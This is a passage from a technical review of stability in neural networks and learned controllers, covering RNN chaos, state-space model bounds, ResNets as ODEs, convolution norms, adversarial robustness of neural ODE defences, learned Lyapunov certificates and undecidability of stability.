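At 7.12 per second, a very small difference would grow about 1.5 million times in two seconds. After training, the mean exponent inside the window was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although one of the ten networks still diverged there. The networks followed the learned pattern even with noise in every unit. But eight to ten seconds after the pulse, Laje and Buonomano found that eight of the ten networks were chaotic and the other two had settled into repeating cycles. The training had stabilised a single response for a limited time,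 so a test confined to that pulse and those two seconds would have missed the chaos in the rest of the network's behaviour.

### State-space models

In machine learning, a state-space model usually means a recurrent network whose update is linear in the state. In Mamba, the best-known example, the coefficients of the update depend on the input. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the update of one state variable as

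$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\,c_t, \qquad 0 < a_t < 1,$$

where both $a_t$ and $c_t$ depend on the input. For a fixed input, the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ is $a_t$, which is less than 1, so the exponent cannot be positive. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves this for Mamba's recurrent blocks in general. Here the structure of the model settles the sign of the exponent for every input, and nobody has to measure it.

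The sign alone does not limit the effect of a changed input, however. Such a change also alters $a_t$, and many small effects might add up over a long sequence. The closest earlier bound that Humphries and Midgley found grows in proportion to the length, unless the timescale that sets $a_t$ stays above some positive minimum. They removed this growth by measuring changes in the timescale as ratios. Suppose that $c_t$ never exceeds $M$ in size and changes by at most $\eta$, and that each timescale changes by at most a factor $e^\rho$. Two runs from the same start, within $M$ of zero, then stay within

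$$\eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$$

of each other at every length. The bound works because a step with a short timescale forgets little of the old error but also adds little new error.

For one state variable with $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the bound is 1.30, and Humphries and Midgley constructed two runs that end up 0.49 apart. The gap is far larger for whole trained blocks, where their proven bounds were more than 100,000 times the largest changes they found by searching for harmful inputs. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) instead gives an LMI that developers can use to favour stability while training a Mamba-based model.

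None of these guarantees automatically extends to a rollout, a long run in which the model's output becomes its next input. The 2026 paper by Hess and colleagues shows this for a simpler linear state-space model with a nonlinear output. In training, the recorded data serve as the input, so the recurrence is linear and chaos cannot make its gradients explode. In a rollout, the model's own output takes the place of the data. Substituting that output into the update gives

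$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + \overline{W}\,\phi(V z_{t-1} + b) + h,$$

which is an ordinary nonlinear RNN and can be chaotic. Its Jacobian contains an extra term from the feedback, so its exponents can be positive even when those of the training-time recurrence are all negative.

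## Convolutional networks with depth treated as time

To apply stability theory to a convolutional network without a loop, researchers treat its layers as steps in time. The idea comes from the residual network (ResNet), whose layers compute

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,g_k(x_k),$$

where $g_k$ is a small network, such as a convolution followed by an activation, and $h = 1$ in the standard design. An Euler step for the differential equation $\dot x = g(t, x)$ has exactly this form. If the equation keeps nearby states together, the network might keep nearby images together too.

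The inventors of the ResNet wanted to make deep networks trainable and did not have differential equations in mind. Murari and Sherry, in *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, credit the mathematician Weinan E with introducing the view of depth as time in 2017. In the same year, Eldad Haber and Lars Ruthotto used it to design stable networks in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*. In 2018, Tian Qi Chen and colleagues replaced fixed layers with the neural ODE, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network and whose steps are chosen by a numerical solver. The bounds derived below hold whether or not the layers of a trained ResNet follow a smooth equation.

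### When a stable flow gives a stable network

Haber and Ruthotto set three conditions: the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of $g$ must have no positive real parts, the weights must change slowly from layer to layer, and the step $h$ must be small enough that $|1 + h\lambda| \le 1$ for each eigenvalue $\lambda$. The weights must change slowly because switching between Jacobians can make differences grow, as in the earlier two-neuron network with $a = 4$.

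*Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) calls stability necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation. For example, if the Jacobian has an eigenvalue $\lambda = -0.5$ and the step size is $h = 1$, each layer halves the difference between two inputs along the corresponding eigenvector, leaving less than 0.1% of it after ten layers. The paper therefore favours Jacobians with almost purely imaginary eigenvalues, which rotate the state without shrinking it.

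Euler steps do not preserve such a rotation. Ehrhardt and colleagues give the example of a frictionless oscillator, $\dot x = p$, $\dot p = -x$, for which $x^2 + p^2$ stays constant. Each Euler step multiplies this quantity by $1 + h^2$. At $h = 1$, the step size of a ResNet, all distances grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, or 32 over ten layers. Updating $x$ first and then using the new $x$ to update $p$ keeps the values bounded for any $h$ between 0 and 2. Ehrhardt and colleagues built a 12-layer network from such steps, and it separated the two spirals with 100% accuracy. Its gradients don't vanish, because the norm of its Jacobian can't fall below 1.

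The review *Ordinary Differential Equations For Deep Learning* (2019) doubts that the analogy with differential equations explains much about ResNets, because numerical analysts design schemes to approximate a solution accurately, and an image classifier has no prescribed solution to approximate. The analogy has been more useful as a source of network designs, which require a way to measure how much a convolution stretches its input.

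### The norm of a convolution

Take a row of four pixels and a filter that replaces each pixel with the sum of itself and its two neighbours. If the ends of the row are joined, the convolution is multiplication by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $A$ is the previous row shifted by one place. For a two-dimensional image with several channels, the same pattern appears in nested blocks. The largest singular value of $A$, also called its spectral norm and written $\|A\|$, is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector.

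The matrix is usually too big to write out. A layer that turns 64 channels of 32×32 pixels into 64 more has a matrix with 4.3 billion entries, although its 3×3 filters contain only 36,864 weights. The Fourier transform avoids this problem because a convolution with joined edges turns a wave into a wave of the same frequency, so each frequency can be treated separately. In the example, the filter multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $1 + 2\cos\omega$. The four frequencies that fit into the row give factors of 3, 1, −1 and 1, so the norm is 3, which a uniform image attains. With many channels, each frequency has a small matrix that links input channels to output channels, here 1,024 matrices of size 64×64. The norm of the convolution is the largest singular value of any of these matrices. Hanie Sedghi, Vineet Gupta and Philip Long published this method in 2018.

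Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of joining its edges. In the example, zero padding removes the two corner entries of $A$, and the norm falls to about 2.62. For a filter that moves one pixel at a time, the maximum over all frequencies is still an upper bound on the norm.

A common shortcut for computing a convolutional layer's norm arranges the filter weights in a small matrix, with one row per output channel, and takes that matrix's norm, which gives the wrong value. Spectral normalisation, a 2018 technique for stabilising the training of image generators, used this shortcut. For the filter $(1, 1, 1)$, it gives $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ instead of 3. The small matrix describes how one patch of the image produces one output pixel, but patches overlap, so each input pixel affects three outputs. With joined edges, the true norm for $k \times k$ filters can be up to $k$ times the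 shortcut's value. If the shortcut gives a norm of 1 for each of ten layers of 3×3 filters, the product of the true norms could be as large as $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

During training, Ehrhardt and colleagues use the power method instead. The method starts with a random image $u$, then repeatedly computes $A^\top A u$ and rescales the result to length 1. The image approaches the one that $A$ stretches most, and $\sqrt{\|A^\top A u\|}$ approaches $\|A\|$. Each repetition needs only one convolution and one transposed convolution. Since the weights change little in one training update, one repetition per update keeps the estimate close. But the estimate approaches the norm from below, so a strict guarantee needs a safety margin or the Fourier bound.

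### From layer norms to a certified radius

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier misclassifies it. A Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole network rules out such examples within the radius $m/(2L)$ given in the first section, where $m$ is the margin between the top two class scores. A change of length $r$ moves each score by at most $Lr$, so it can't reverse the order of the top two while $2Lr$ is smaller than $m$.

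Suppose the top two scores are 4 and 1, so $m = 3$. With $L = 1$, the certified radius is 1.5. On a 28×28 image with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, that covers a change of just under 0.054 in every pixel at once. With $L = 1{,}024$, the product bound in the earlier ten-layer example, the radius is 0.0015, which is useless in practice. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly gives a slightly larger radius. This difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt2 L$, so the radius becomes $m/(\sqrt2 L)$, or 2.12 for $L = 1$.

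The product bound multiplies the largest stretch factor of each layer, so it is loose when different layers stretch different directions most. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the two together leave every distance unchanged, but the bound is 4. For a residual layer $x + g(x)$, the bound is $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(g)$, where $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$. If that constant is 0.1 in every layer, the bound for fifty layers is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$. The bound for a residual layer is never below 1, even if the correction $g$ pulls states together.

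### A layer that cannot expand distances

The cure is to choose a correction that always points downhill on a convex function, the many-dimensional version of a bowl. Ehrhardt and colleagues use

$$x \mapsto x - h A^\top f(Ax + b),$$

where $f$ is ReLU. In an ordinary residual layer the outer matrix is free, but here it is tied to the inner one. For a convolution, $A^\top$ is the transposed convolution with the same filter.

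They derive the step-size condition from convex analysis, but the slope inequality used earlier for contraction gives the same result. Let $d$ be the difference between two inputs and $p$ the difference between the corresponding values of $f(Ax + b)$.

1. Since the slopes of $f$ lie between 0 and 1, $p_i\,((Ad)_i - p_i) \ge 0$ for every unit. Adding these up gives $p^\top A d \ge \|p\|^2$.
2. The outputs differ by $d - hA^\top p$, and the square of its length is $\|d\|^2 - 2h\,p^\top A d + h^2\|A^\top p\|^2$.
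3. By step 1, and because $\|A^\top p\| \le \|A\|\,\|p\|$, this is at most $\|d\|^2 - h\,(2 - h\|A\|^2)\,\|p\|^2$.

The layer therefore cannot expand distances if

$$0 \le h \le \frac{2}{\|A\|^2}.$$

The continuous flow $\dot x = -A^\top f(Ax+b)$ never expands distances, whatever the size of $A$, so the upper limit on $h$ comes from taking discrete steps. The filter $(1, 1, 1)$ has norm 3, which allows $h$ up to 2/9. Using the reshaped norm $\sqrt3$ instead would allow $h = 2/3$. With periodic boundaries and $b = 0$, a uniform positive image $x$ would then become $x - \tfrac23 \cdot 9x = -5x$, so the layer would stretch some distances fivefold.

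A chain of such layers has $L \le 1$ at any depth, so the bound no longer worsens as layers are added. Ehrhardt and colleagues fix the total time that a block simulates and split it into more steps whenever the norm of $A$ grows during training.

They compared this design with an ordinary ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Both networks trained on 30,000 unaltered images and reached 88–89% accuracy. They then attacked both networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises the classifier's error fastest, while keeping the total change within a limit. After 100 steps on each of 1,000 test images, the non-expansive network kept more of its accuracy. Ehrhardt and colleagues expect a larger loss of accuracy on unaltered images for harder datasets, and Murari and Sherry list closing that gap as an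 open problem. They describe combining contractive layers with expansive ones as a partial remedy.

The same layers help in medical imaging and other tasks that reconstruct an image by applying a denoising network repeatedly. Murari and Sherry show an unconstrained denoiser diverging under repeated use, while one built from non-expansive steps converges and removes noise about equally well.

### Why a classifier must expand some distances

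Some inputs that lie close together belong to different classes, and a classifier has to separate them. If a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ gives different labels to two images at distance $d$, their margins can add up to at most $\sqrt2 L d$. A network with $L = 1$ can therefore separate close pairs only with small margins. Since stability at every input would prevent larger margins for these pairs, it is more useful to measure where a network expands distances and by how much.

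Ordinary Lyapunov exponents describe behavior over infinite time, so they can't measure how sensitive a network of finite depth is to its input. For example, the one-bit memory $\dot x = -x + 2\tanh x$ can be treated as a classifier that sorts starting values by sign. Every starting value except zero has an exponent of −0.83, so the exponent doesn't show that inputs near the boundary are sensitive. But if the system stops at $t = 5$, a small change to a starting value of 0.001 has grown almost 150-fold, an exponential rate of about +1.

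A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures this rate. For an input $x$ and a network with $\ell$ layers it is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac1\ell \log \big\| J_\ell J_{\ell-1} \cdots J_1 \big\|,$$

with the Jacobians taken along the path of $x$. The formula is that of the largest exponent without the limit. Its value depends on the input, so it can be drawn as a map. In fluid mechanics, ridges on such maps mark the lines that separate bodies of water that do not mix.

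Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, drew these maps for trained classifiers. Their first task was to classify 40,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating the two classes. Every network reached at least 98% accuracy. Ridges of high exponents ran along the decision boundary, most clearly in narrow, deep networks. The total stretching on the ridge levelled off as depth increased, since the network only has to turn the gap between neighbouring points of different classes into an output difference of about 1.

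The ridges faded in wider networks. A wide hidden layer can spread the points across enough dimensions for a linear output layer to separate them. Storm and colleagues checked this by leaving the hidden weights random and training only the output layer. The error fell as width increased, though training the full network still gave a lower error. A network can therefore have a decision boundary even if its map is flat.

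The second test used the MNIST digits and a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit cluster and larger between clusters. Images with larger exponents were also misclassified more often, and ten networks trained from different starting weights gave more uncertain predictions for them. Along an adversarial path that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and fell beyond it.

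All these networks were fully connected. Storm and colleagues expect the method to work for convolutional networks too, which is plausible because the formula requires only Jacobians, but they did not test it. Convolutional networks for images are also usually far wider than 20 units, and greater width made the ridges fade.

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, found the same ridges in neural ODEs that separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They add another reason to prefer finite-time exponents. One input can lie on the path that another input follows and still belong to the other class, because the class depends on where each state is at the final time. The ridge matched the decision boundary both when the weights were constant and when they changed over time in five stages. The match was not exact because the exponent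 leaves out the final linear layer.

They then added a penalty on large exponents to the training objective. When the penalty covered the whole run of 10 time units, trajectories became shorter, but the final layer compensated and the decision boundary barely changed. Penalising only the early part, the first 2 units in one network and 6 in the other, widened the band of low-confidence predictions around the boundary, preserved accuracy and took less computation. A wider band makes confident mistakes rarer, but it does not by itself move the boundary farther from the data, so an attacker may still be able to flip the answer with an equally small change. The evidence so far comes from two-dimensional toy data.

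### Defences built on stable equilibria

A more ambitious defence gives each class its own stable equilibrium, so that the dynamics erase a small disturbance before the network produces its output. TisODE, an earlier neural ODE defence, relied on the weaker properties that trajectories of a differential equation never cross and that training kept the motion slow near the end. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) point out that the equation $\dot z = 0$ has both properties but removes no disturbance.

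Their design, SODEF, passes the image through an ordinary convolutional network, which produces a list of features $z(0)$. A neural ODE $\dot z = g(z)$ then runs for a time $T$, and a fixed linear layer reads off the class. The weight vectors of that layer point as far away from one another as possible, to keep the equilibria of different classes apart. Training adds three penalties:

- $\|g(z(0))\|$ should be small, so that the features start near an equilibrium.
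- The diagonal entries of the Jacobian of $g$ should be negative.
- Each diagonal entry should be larger in size than all the other entries in its row combined. Together with the second condition, this forces every eigenvalue to have a negative real part.

These penalties apply to averages, so they guarantee nothing about a particular image. It is also impossible for every feature vector to be a stable equilibrium. If $g$ were zero throughout some region, its Jacobian there would be zero too, and a disturbed state would not return. Kang and colleagues prove a version of this and aim instead for a finite number of equilibria with features nearby. The stability argument also covers only what happens from $z(0)$ onward. The convolutional network before that point has no Lipschitz bound, so a tiny change to the image may move the features out of the right basin before the argument applies.

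The reported gains in robustness were nevertheless large. On CIFAR-10, SODEF classified 55.59% of images correctly under a PGD attack, compared with 3.80% for TisODE. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 79.10% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, compared with 0% for the same network without an ODE. Accuracy rose steeply with the running time, from 4.87% at $T = 5$ to 30.66% at $T = 7$ and 78.80% at $T = 8$.

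This rise fits the theory, since stable dynamics need time to remove a disturbance. But convergence also shrinks the gradient that an attack follows, so the rise could also mean that attacks are failing to find adversarial examples that still exist. Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack use gradients. The fourth, Square, uses only the network's output to choose changes to the input. Accuracy under Square was already 84.67% at $T = 1$ and hardly changed with $T$.

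Kang and colleagues also attached SODEF to a network trained with TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, standard loss (uses gradients) | 56.08% | 70.90% |
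| APGD, targeted (uses gradients) | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB (uses gradients) | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square (no gradients) | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square, which doesn't use gradients, was the weakest attack on plain TRADES but the strongest single attack on the version with SODEF. An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this reversal suggests that the gradients had become misleading. When the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change instead, a gradient attack was still the strongest.

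### Masked gradients and later tests

Huang, Yu and colleagues had raised this objection about their own network, SONet, a year earlier in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020). Each SONet block connects two groups of units through weights $W$ in one direction and $-W^\top$ in the other, with a little damping. They claim that this keeps any two nearby inputs close for all time. However, their proof relies on the Jacobian's eigenvalues having negative real parts, which does not guarantee this, and their experiments set the damping to zero.

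On CIFAR-10, SONet seemed to beat adversarial training even though it was not trained on attacked images. A ResNet with only its first layer replaced by a stabilised block did slightly better than SONet. Huang and colleagues then tried two attacks that are less likely to fail when gradients are masked. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack uses a loss with more reliable gradients, and SPSA estimates an attack direction from the network's outputs alone.

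| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| ResNet with one stabilised block | 91.57% | 62.35% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet trained with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

They traced the effect to the numerical solver. An adaptive solver chooses its step sizes based on the input, which disturbs the gradients that PGD follows. A larger version of the one-block network kept up to 71.20% accuracy under PGD with an adaptive solver, but 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers. An ordinary neural ODE without the stabilising structure showed the same pattern. This comparison alone is not decisive, because each network was also trained with its own solver. The CW and SPSA results are stronger evidence, because those attacks broke the same networks that withstood PGD.

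SODEF also showed signs of masking in tests by its developers, Kang and colleagues. They tested it on adversarial images made with PGD on a separate ResNet that had no ODE. SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 34% on these images, compared with 55.59% under direct attack, although images made for another network usually work less well than a direct attack. Kang and colleagues name masked gradients as a possible cause. They add that 34% is still far above what other neural ODEs achieve under direct attack. That comparison is biased in SODEF's favour, because 34% is only an upper limit on its accuracy against the strongest attack.

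*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) retested SODEF on top of a TRADES network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The evaluators attacked the combined model directly, and also attacked the TRADES network alone with three different losses. They counted a success if any of the resulting images fooled SODEF. They found no significant improvement over static models, which do no extra optimisation or computation at test time, across the defences they examined.

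A successor to SODEF that aims for asymptotically stable equilibria gained 1.76 percentage points over it on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but masked gradients are known to defeat PGD, so the gain may not reflect real robustness. A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attack failing. Ehrhardt and colleagues point to FI-ODE, a 2022 method that trains a neural ODE and then certifies that its state cannot leave a chosen set, even under perturbation. For image classification, this can be the set of states in which the correct class has the highest score.

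## What a stability proof guarantees and what no algorithm can decide

A stability certificate has assumptions of its own. To get from "this system is proved stable" to "this system will behave well", one needs four premises:

1. The equations in the proof match the system that is running.
2. The certificate covers the states that the system visits.
3. Disturbances stay within the set that the proof allows.
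4. The property proved is the one the user wants.

A proof can be free of mathematical errors while any one of these premises is false.

### Where the argument can break

Engineers often design a controller on a model learned from data. In a Koopman model, an encoder network adds extra features to the measured state, in the hope that the enlarged state follows linear equations. Suppose the real system is $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$, where $u$ is the controller's action, so the state doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. Let the encoder add one feature $z$ that happens to equal $x$, and let the learned model be

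$$x_{k+1} = 2z_k + u_k, \qquad z_{k+1} = 0.$$

The model predicts the next $x$ perfectly, because $z_k = x_k$. It gets the next $z$ wrong, but a training loss that scores only one-step predictions of $x$ does not penalise that error. For this model, the controller that minimises the sum of $x^2 + 3u^2$ over time is $u = -z/2$, and it brings the model to rest within two steps. On the real system, the encoder recomputes $z$ from the measured $x$ at every step, so the same controller gives $x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k$ and the state diverges.

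*Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2026) found the same failure in simulation. Abuduweili and Liu trained 40 standard Koopman controllers on four systems that are unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Every controller stabilised its own model but was locally unstable on the simulated system. In one run, the model predicted recovery from a tilt of 0.6°, but the simulated pole fell.

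Abuduweili and Liu prove that stability carries over from the model to the real system if, near the target, the model also predicts its own features correctly to first order. Every eigenvalue of the real closed loop is then an eigenvalue of the model's closed loop. The example above violates this condition, since the real loop has the eigenvalue 1.5 while both of the model's are 0. When they built the condition into the model, using a linear fit to recorded data near the target, all 40 new controllers stabilised the simulated systems. Their theorem also implies that a model forced to be stable without control can never meet the condition for an unstable system, so designers who force this stability lose the guarantee for the real system.

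Even with exact equations, showing that $V$ decreases in a region does not prove the region safe, because the state may leave it. Take $x_{k+1} = Ax_k$, where $A$ has rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, and $V = x_1^2 + 200x_2^2$. Suppose someone has checked that $V$ decreases, but only on the square where both entries lie between −1 and 1. The state $(1, 1)$ moves in one step to $(10.5, 0.5)$, outside the square. The Lyapunov argument covers only initial states in a set $\{V \le c\}$ contained in the square. The largest such set is $\{V \le 1\}$, which fills less than 6% of the square.

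The behavior that a stability proof guarantees can fail abruptly as a disturbance grows. In the system $\dot x = -x + x^3 + d$, $d$ is an unknown disturbance. If $|d| \le 0.3$, then $V = x^2/2$ decreases whenever $|x|$ is between 0.34 and 0.78, so every trajectory that starts with $|x| \le 0.78$ ends up within 0.34 of zero. Under a constant disturbance of 0.38, a trajectory that starts at zero still settles at about 0.52, but at 0.39 there is no positive equilibrium and the trajectory escapes to infinity.

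A proof may also establish the wrong property. The model $x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k + u_k$, with inputs between −1 and 1 and a sigmoid that maps its state to an output between 0 and 1, is BIBO stable because its output is bounded. But once $x$ exceeds 2, no allowed input can bring it back, and the output rises towards 1. Stronger properties can be just as irrelevant. A model whose state decays to zero regardless of its input is contracting, and one weather model discussed later remained stable but lost its seasonal cycle. For a controller that has to balance a pole, though, convergence to one equilibrium is close to what the user wants, and much of the work on learned certificates concerns such tasks.

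### Learning a Lyapunov function

A controller network $u = \pi(x)$ and the system it steers, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, form a loop like that of an RNN, except that part of the loop runs through the physical world. There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function $V$, so researchers train a second network to represent it. *Deep Lyapunov Function* (Mehrjou and Schölkopf, 2019) did this for small systems of equations by penalising the second network at sampled states where $V$ was not positive or did not decrease. The paper acknowledges that a finite number of samples proves nothing about the states in between.

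Later methods usually have three stages:

1. Propose a candidate. Training adjusts $\pi$ and $V$ together so that $V$ decreases at sampled states. Many methods start from a controller designed for the linearised system.
2. Search for violations. Gradient steps, as in a PGD attack, look for states where $V$ increases, and these states join the training data.
3. Certify a region. A verifier bounds the change in $V$ over whole boxes of states instead of single points. The largest set $\{V \le c\}$ inside the verified region is then a certified part of the basin of attraction.

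*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Ya-Chien Chang and colleagues with popularising this approach. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the 2019 method by Chang and colleagues was flawed because it did not force the learned controller to output the action that holds the system at its target, so the target might not be an equilibrium.

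Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, reduce the work of certification by giving $V$ a special structure. They use

$$V(x) = \tfrac12\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2,$$

where $G$ is a network that changes every distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$, with $\mu > 0$. $V$ then lies between $\tfrac12\mu^2\|x\|^2$ and $\tfrac12\nu^2\|x\|^2$, so it is positive away from zero for any weights, and only the decrease needs checking. In each box, the verifier encloses the dynamics between two linear functions and uses a binary variable for each ReLU that could be either on or off. It then computes an upper bound on $V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k)$. If the bound is negative, the whole box passes.

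For an inverted pendulum, they verified the decrease on a square of area 576, measured in radians times radians per second. The region certified with the learned function had an average area of 132 over five runs, compared with 60 for a plain quadratic $V$. Checking further rings around the square, without retraining, raised these averages to 821 and 324. The pendulum was an easy case, because its motor could exert about eight times the largest torque due to gravity. On a second task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic $V$ did better after the same expansion, with 56 against 24 for the learned function.

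Li and colleagues studied systems with more variables, building on a theorem of Vladimir Zubov about a function that is below 1 exactly on the basin of attraction. A running estimate of this function shows roughly where the edge of the basin lies, so they can sample training states on both sides of it. The table gives the volumes of the resulting regions.

| System | State variables | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues | Strongest check passed |
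|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | Formal proof |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Formal proof |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Search found no violation |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | Simulated trajectories |

Measuring gains in many dimensions by volume makes them look larger than they are. For the six-variable quadrotor, the 150,000-fold increase corresponds to a region about seven times as wide in each direction.

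The time needed for a formal proof rises steeply with dimension. The verifier needed about 4 seconds for each two-variable system and 21 hours for the pole on a cart. For the six-variable quadrotor, it took 58 hours to prove only that trajectories cannot leave one smaller set. With 12 variables, a longer search could often still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so the learned $V$ was not a valid certificate. The remaining evidence comes from more than a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged. If the starts were random, the share of failing starts is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. But a disturbance may push the system into failing states more often than random sampling would. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) also relies on sampled points for a ten-variable example, and says formal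 verification in high dimensions is a challenge for current tools.

Many of these proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where $V$ is nearly flat and its decrease is too slight for the verifier to confirm. They show that the state reaches this neighbourhood, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. Li and colleagues choose the excluded set so that a state that enters it can't leave, which is enough for most practical purposes. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that also proves convergence.

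### Certificates that allow for model error

The methods so far assume that $f$ is known exactly. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add an unknown disturbance $d$, so that $\dot x = f(x, \pi(x)) + Gd$, where $G$ is a fixed matrix and $d$ is never larger than a known bound $\varepsilon(x)$. $V$ must decrease even under the worst disturbance:

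$$\nabla V \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) + \|\nabla V\,G\|\,\varepsilon(x) < 0.$$

They require this only outside a small ball around the equilibrium. The state then ends up in a bounded set, as in the cubic example with $|d| \le 0.3$, and need not converge to a point. Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, including a planar quadrotor and a robot arm. The guarantee holds only if the error bound $\varepsilon(x)$ is correct, and someone has to supply that bound. Recorded data show how large the model's error has been, but the error may be larger in states that the data do not cover.

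A stability proof can also allow for errors in how strongly the controller acts. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), the action that reaches a pendulum may differ from the command by up to 25%. Under this uncertainty, an LMI method certified a region of area 0.80. A neural-network verifier certified an area of about 6.0 for the initial controller and certificate, and training the two together raised the area to 8.1.

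*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests a safety filter under conditions that differ from those in training. The filter uses a learned function that marks out safe states, and it corrects a planner's actions to keep the system inside them. The training data came from a simulation with a friction coefficient of 1.0. The planner alone was unsafe on 3 of 16 obstacle layouts when friction was 0.85, and on 7 when it was 0.70. With the filter, it was unsafe on none at 0.85 and on 1 at 0.70. The filtered planner therefore had fewer failures even though the filter's model was wrong, but the difference at 0.70 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

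### Stability that no program can decide

The verifiers above work on a bounded region. Asking whether a network is stable from every start can be much harder. In 2001 Vincent Blondel, Olivier Bournez, Pascal Koiran and John Tsitsiklis studied the system

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{sat}(Dx_k),$$

where $\mathrm{sat}$ cuts each entry off at −1 and 1. This is an RNN without input whose activation is the output function of Chua and Yang's cells. They proved that its global asymptotic stability is undecidable. No program can take any matrix $D$ of fractions and always give the correct answer, yes or no, in finite time. According to Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, they proved the same for continuous maps made of linear pieces with only three state variables.

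Many such results use the fact that a dynamical system can simulate a computer, with the state as its memory and each update as one instruction. A question about the system's long-run behavior can then amount to asking whether a program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. This method is harder to apply to stability than to the behavior of a single trajectory, because stability concerns every starting state, including those that encode no meaningful memory.

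Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extends the result to ReLU networks with one identity:

$$\mathrm{sat}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) - 1.$$

For $z = 2$, the right-hand side is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, as it should be. A ReLU network with two hidden units per state variable can therefore reproduce the saturated system exactly. No program can decide the stability of every linear system controlled by a ReLU network, because it could then also decide the stability of every saturated system, which is impossible.

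Löfberg found a similar reduction for model predictive control, a widely used method that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Suppose the system is $x_{k+1} = 2Ax_k + u_k$, and the controller picks the action $u_k$ that minimises $\|u_k\|^2 + \|x_{k+1}\|^2$ while keeping each entry of $x_{k+1}$ between −1 and 1. The next state is then $\mathrm{sat}(Ax_k)$, so the difficulty arises even for a controller that plans only one step ahead.

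Individual networks can still be certified despite these theorems. The LMI tests for contraction do so in polynomial time, and Korda presents a more general method that searches for a polynomial $V$ by convex optimisation, with examples of up to 50 state variables and networks of up to 30 layers. A successful search proves that the system is stable, but after a failed one the system may still be stable, and one can try polynomials of higher degree. No formula in the weights can give a degree at which to stop, because checking up to that degree would decide stability, which is undecidable. Likewise, any sound test that always halts must fail to certify some stable networks.

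### Arnold's problem

In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide the stability of an equilibrium of $\dot x = F(x)$ when the components of $F$ are polynomials with rational coefficients. Linearisation is not always enough, because stability can depend on the higher-order terms when some eigenvalues have zero real part. Arnold conjectured that no such algorithm exists once the degree and the number of variables are high enough.

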